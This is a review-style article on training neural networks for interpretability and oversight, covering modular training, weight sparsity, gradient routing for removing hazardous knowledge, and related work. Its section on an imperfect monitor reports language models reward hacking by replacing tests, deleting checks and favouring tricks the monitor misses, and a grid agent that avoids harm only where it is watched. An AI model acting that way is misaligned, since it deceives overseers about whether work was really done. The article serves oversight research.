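The neurons in an ordinary layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so training has no reason to put neurons that work together side by side. In a brain, long connections use up energy and space. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, imitate this cost in a method they call brain-inspired modular training:

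1. Give every neuron coordinates, for example on a flat sheet with one row per layer.
2. Add a charge to the loss for each connection, equal to its length times the size of its weight.
3. Every 200 training steps, take the most strongly connected neurons in each layer and swap each one with whichever neuron in that layer reduces the total charge most.

Leaving out a small similar charge on the constants, the loss is

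$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_{c}d_c\,|w_c|$$

where d_c is the length of connection c, w_c is its weight, and λ sets the strength of the charge. If two layers are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.5 costs 0.05 between neurons directly above each other and 0.55 between neurons that are also 1 apart sideways. The swaps help because gradient descent changes weights gradually and can get stuck with long connections.

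In one test, a network had to compute y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two separate parts, one for each output. A person looking at a drawing of the weights can see no route from x₁ to y₁. The drawing includes every weight, but those close to zero are too thin to see.

It is possible to see a network's modules without understanding what they do. Another network, trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59, formed three modules. Liu and colleagues compare these to voters in a majority vote that corrects errors. But removing any one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. A majority vote among three reliable voters would still give the right answer without one of them, so each module probably supplies something that the others lack.

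The penalty lowered accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 98.5% to 98.0%, or a third more errors. On the formulas, the loss rose 1.3-fold for the two-strand example and about 8-fold and 11-fold for two others, though it stayed small. Every network was small enough to train on a laptop processor within two hours. Tiny changes to the starting weights, with a standard deviation of one millionth, altered much of the wiring near the output, so an overseer would have to map the network again after each retraining.

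Noise can produce modular wiring as well. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions of four inputs while adding noise to each neuron. For a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the expected loss by

$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_{j,k}w_{jk}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha}$$

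where h_j is the activation of hidden neuron j, w_jk is its weight to output k, and σ sets the noise level. With α = 0, this is the usual penalty on large weights, and mixing the four signals costs nothing extra. With α = 1 or 2, active neurons with strong connections become expensive, and the network learned to keep the signals apart. Stronger noise gave more modular wiring but a higher test loss. The number of training examples needed also grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task, which is discouraging for language, where there may be a great many.

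Topographic models apply the idea of neurons with coordinates to larger networks. They train neighbouring neurons to respond alike, as neighbouring cells in the brain often do. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) applies this to small language models and image classifiers such as ResNet-50, and reports no significant loss of performance. But the resulting map is smooth, with no boundaries between functions, so an overseer cannot tell from it what could safely be removed.

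### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) take a blunter approach. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They keep fewer weights as training proceeds, until about 1 in 1,000 remain nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

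The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that can do the task alone. They froze every other component at its average activation and required the circuit to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

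The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with equal loss on ordinary code. Freezing only the components in the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model relied on them.

The circuit for closing a string is small enough to describe in full. One neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

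Tracing a circuit for closing Python lists came closer to an audit, because it exposed a way the model can fail. The model must decide whether to end a list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether there is a list inside the list. Gao and colleagues found that it detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose a nested list has two open brackets in 10 tokens and a flat list has one in 10. The averages are 0.2 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 100 tokens and still has two open brackets, its average falls to 0.02 and the model will treat it as flat.

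The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and then produced it in the complete model. They also got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Longer lists caused errors in dense models of similar ability too, so studying the sparse model exposed a flaw in models not trained to be readable. The researchers did not test whether someone without the circuit would have found the same flaw, perhaps by trying long lists.

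An auditor would also need to know what to look for, because the pruning starts from a chosen task. The researchers interpreted only three circuits, which they picked because they seemed simple, and each took about a day's work. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and the researchers think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. An auditor would have no such examples for a behaviour that nobody had suspected.

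Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making the network wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves performance and makes circuits smaller, but the models have not stayed interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to reach the level of the leading models.

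They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate activations between them at each layer. They then edited the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the edit to the dense model. This sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a channel that predicts colons had a weaker effect.

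*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a list of explained weights is not yet an account of what the model does.

### Choosing where a capability goes

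Both of these methods leave the overseer to work out what each part does. Gradient routing settles that in advance, by letting chosen training data change only chosen parts of the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, implement it by replacing a unit's activation a with

$$\tilde a = m\,a+(1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where m is 1 if the current example may train the unit and 0 if it may not. The stop function returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. The value is a in both cases, so the prediction stays the same and only the learning differs. Myopic training blocks gradients between tokens in much the same way.

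In a simple test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from those numbers. They let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. A new decoder that received only the last 16 could reconstruct 5 to 9, but gave nearly the same blur for every image of 0 to 4.

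Routing a few examples to one part of a network can also draw related content there. In a language model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed a single token, "California", to one channel. The words most closely aligned with that channel then included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this effect absorption. Once labelled examples have built useful units in the chosen part, related unlabelled examples use the same units, so most of what the network learns from the unlabelled examples goes there too.

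Absorption is the main advantage over filtering, which leaves unwanted text out of the training data. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as usual.

In an early test on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology to a small group of units, then deleted the units. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion damaged the model's performance in general, not only on virology. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then tried to restore its virology with two examples. Its loss was still 0.18 above the original on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text, which correspond to increases in perplexity of about 20% and 3%.

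Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the method less destructive. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer of a 254-million-parameter model for biology, and trained it on Wikipedia:

- Articles labelled as biology update only the reserved parts.
- A tenth of the other articles pass through the model with the reserved parts switched off, so that it learns to work without them.
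- The remaining articles, some of which contain unlabelled biology, train everything.

After training, they deleted the reserved parts and measured how much further training it took to bring the model's performance on biology back to that of a model trained on everything.

| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
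| Leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 350 |
| Gradient masking, then deletion | 350 |

The unlearning method had mostly hidden the knowledge, while masking removed it about as thoroughly as never teaching it. The masked model was also slightly worse in general, by the equivalent of 5% or 6% of training compute, which may explain part of its resistance to relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of equal general ability, its lead over the narrower filter disappeared late in relearning.

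They also measured absorption directly, using a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, though these are tiny models.

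*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to several removable modules and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. A developer could switch on a virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. The paper's performance score is the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. On children's stories sorted by topic, a model with four removable modules scored 0.94 on the main topics, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. With up to 20 modules, the score was around 0.88.

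In one configuration, the score for a topic was 0.61 when its module was switched off and 0.65 when the training data was filtered instead. Neither score is close to zero, because stories on different topics share most of their language. One training run replaced five separate runs on filtered data. Roland and colleagues also report that the modular models continued to match the filtered ones closely as model size increased.

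All of this requires routing from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that had already learned it. With gradient masking alone, the model still answered 68.4% of questions correctly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, after those parts were removed, because masking controls where new learning goes but doesn't move existing knowledge. The paper's full method also has to make the original parts forget, and it ends with a further cleanup.

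### Training with a monitor that misses some cheating

Removing a subject like biology is a form of control, but it doesn't help much with behaviour an overseer can only partly see. Cloud and colleagues studied this problem in a 5×5 grid world, where an agent was supposed to walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainers could tell which one it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could see which squares they could check. When trained with ordinary rewards and penalties, the agent learned to avoid ghosts on squares the trainers could check and to walk to nearby ghosts on the other squares.

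The researchers then gave the agent two modules and routed each checked episode to the module for the square it had reached. After training, they used only the diamond module. The resulting agent did better than the alternatives even when the trainers could check only 1% of squares. With 5% checked, it matched agents trained with six times as much checking.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applied this to language models. Models trained by reinforcement learning often find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can run a monitor that flags hacks and deducts reward for them. But if the monitor misses some kinds of hack, those kinds earn the most reward after the deduction.

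Their method adds two small sets of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to remove. Both are active while the model attempts the target task. Leaving out scaling factors, the updates for the two sets follow the gradients

$$g_{\text{keep}}=\nabla(\ell_{\text{unflagged}}+\ell_{\text{anchor}}),\qquad g_{\text{remove}}=\nabla(\ell_{\text{unflagged}}+2\,\ell_{\text{flagged}})$$

where each ℓ is the loss on one group of attempts. Flagged attempts train only the removable neurons, with double weight. Anchor attempts come from a similar task that offers no way to cheat, and the model makes them with the removable neurons switched off. The monitor never changes the reward in this version, so the model gains nothing by learning to evade it.

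In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target value and return both its solution and the code that tests it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the check that each number appears only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first of these.

With a reward penalty, the model stopped using that trick and deleted the check in about 26% of attempts. The monitor would have reported no cheating. With gradient routing, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training, but after the researchers deleted the removable neurons, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version where cheating was impossible. When both sets of neurons trained on every attempt, deleting one set still left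 a cheating rate of about 22%, so most of the reduction came from the routing itself.

This is the clearest gain for an overseer from any of these methods, although the monitor itself detected no more than before. The set-up favoured the method, because without routing the model mainly learned the one trick that the monitor could detect, and the other tricks never became common under routing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that deletion would remove a hidden trick the model had already learned well.

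Six toy environments come closer to testing that. In one, a small model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor didn't detect "indeed". With ordinary training, the model used both words often. Penalising flagged hacks made it use "indeed" every time. Gradient routing suppressed both kinds of hack, but here Ward and colleagues also penalised flagged hacks whenever the model ran without its removable neurons, so the result can't be credited to routing alone.

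Other remedies also did fairly well. Asking for the bad behaviour in the prompt during training, then dropping the request afterwards, reduced cheating in the main experiment but did not eliminate it. This method matched gradient routing in a variant where only half the prompts allowed cheating.

### Modules that nobody assigned

Gradient routing needs labels, and an overseer may not know which functions to separate. Golechha and colleagues (2025) proposed clusterability training, which needs no labels and instead penalizes a network for weights that connect different preset groups of neurons. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) compares this with a new method in which the groups compete, and only the group with the strongest activations stays on for each image. The training loss rewards a clear winner for each image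 and equal use of the groups over many images.

The researchers used a small image classifier with four groups per layer and 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows how much the most active group reveals about the class, measured by mutual information, which can't exceed 1.39 with four groups. The last two columns show how selective the damage was when the researchers removed a group, measured as the drop in accuracy on the classes that used the group most minus the drop on all other classes.

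| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information | Selectivity, middle layer | Selectivity, last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Clusterability | 57.7% | 0.049 | 21.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 | 11.0 points | 18.2 points |

Competition made the choice of group 18 times as informative about the class, but in the middle layer, removing a group was hardly more selective than in an ordinary network. A monitor could therefore use the winning group to guess the class even if other parts of the network also matter for that class. In the last hidden layer, removing a group was more selective than in an ordinary network. Clusterability training made the damage from removing a group more selective in the middle layer, but one or two groups handled most of the classes. Each method lowered accuracy by only about a point.

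Many large language models have separate parts called experts. In these mixture-of-experts models, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of the experts in each layer, which saves compute. It would be convenient if one expert handled medicine and another mathematics. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested whether experts divide up this way in two open models. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and they sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning.

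If an expert handled a single subject, its 20 features would all fall in one group. Random assignment would spread them across about 16.6 groups. The average in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 11.3. Its experts are only a little more coherent than chance, so the architecture's boundaries are a poor guide to what each part does. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated subjects can easily share an expert because they rarely occur together and so don't interfere with each other. Training also pushes the router to use all experts about equally, which can split a single subject across several experts.

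Functions can also be separate when no neuron is. Suppose a network computes two unrelated quantities, a and b, and stores them in two neurons as

$$n_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad n_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

Removing either neuron damages both a and b. But (n₁ + n₂)/√2 equals a, so removing that combination erases a and leaves b intact. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for such combinations in networks that had no special training.

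Saha and colleagues scored how well removing one part of a network impaired one task while sparing another, and the reverse. In a recurrent network trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks, the score for two unrelated tasks was 0.00 when they removed whole neurons. It rose to 0.37 when they could rotate the activations first, and to 0.47 with more flexible linear maps. This is encouraging for oversight, because ordinary networks may already have some modularity without any loss of performance. But finding it required examples of both tasks. For vision and language models, they mainly tested whether similar items lay close together in each part, which is weaker evidence than impairing one function and sparing another.

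Whether a concept sits in one neuron may also depend on the kind of concept. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a language model whose units combine two detectors, A and B, each between 0 and 1, as either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A but not B"). Features tied to particular tokens sat in single units, while abstract concepts were spread over many units, more so in deeper layers. This is a problem for auditors, who are more likely to look for something like deception than for a particular word.

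Oskin's model also shows how training for readability can backfire. A detector is easier to read if it is always close to 0 or 1, so the training penalised the average of v(1 − v), where v is its value. That average equals

$$\mu(1-\mu)-\text{var}(v)$$

where μ is the mean of v. A detector that gives 0.9 half the time and 0.1 otherwise has a penalty of 0.09. One that always gives 0.01 has a penalty of about 0.01 and detects nothing. Training drove units to such constants until Oskin required each one to vary. The finished model performed about as well as a conventional one, and 78% of its feed-forward detectors were clear and responded to context. Only about half of them stood for something a person could name from the words they promoted.

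### Whether knowing the place helps

Most of these experiments measured properties of the network rather than how well people could oversee it. None of them gave one group of auditors a modular network and another group an ordinary one with the same hidden flaw, then compared how often each group found it. Using modules to detect when a model is using a particular capability is similarly untested. Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activity in the module where a capability is stored could reveal its use, but their main experiments remove modules rather than monitor them.

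Work on editing facts in language models gives a reason not to assume that knowing where a function sits makes it easier to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used a method that adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restores the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring a place brings back the right answer, the model is supposed to store the fact there. The researchers then edited the weights at different layers to make the model give a new answer. Knowing where a fact appeared to be stored was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Some layers worked better than others, whatever the fact.

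Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that how well an edit to a stored fact works depends on how researchers locate the fact in the network. Searching for components that preserve the output can turn up ones that only pass the answer along. When the researchers instead edited the components that look up the fact, the changes held better across different phrasings and were harder to undo with further training.

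In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that the best possible edits at randomly chosen places in a model could change its behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour comes from the edited place.

Training for readable units may still make edits more precise. In Oskin's model, edits in the deep layers were 50 to 184 times more local than in a conventional network. Adding a penalty on units that respond together moved one concept from 562 entangled units into a single unit, without lowering quality. The penalty also made concepts share fewer parts, and nobody has measured whether that makes the model worse at combining ideas in new ways.

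The purpose of an edit probably also matters. To override a fact, an editor needs only one place from which the new answer can reach the output. But an editor who wants to remove hazardous knowledge has to change every place that holds it, because someone may be able to recover it from a single missed copy.
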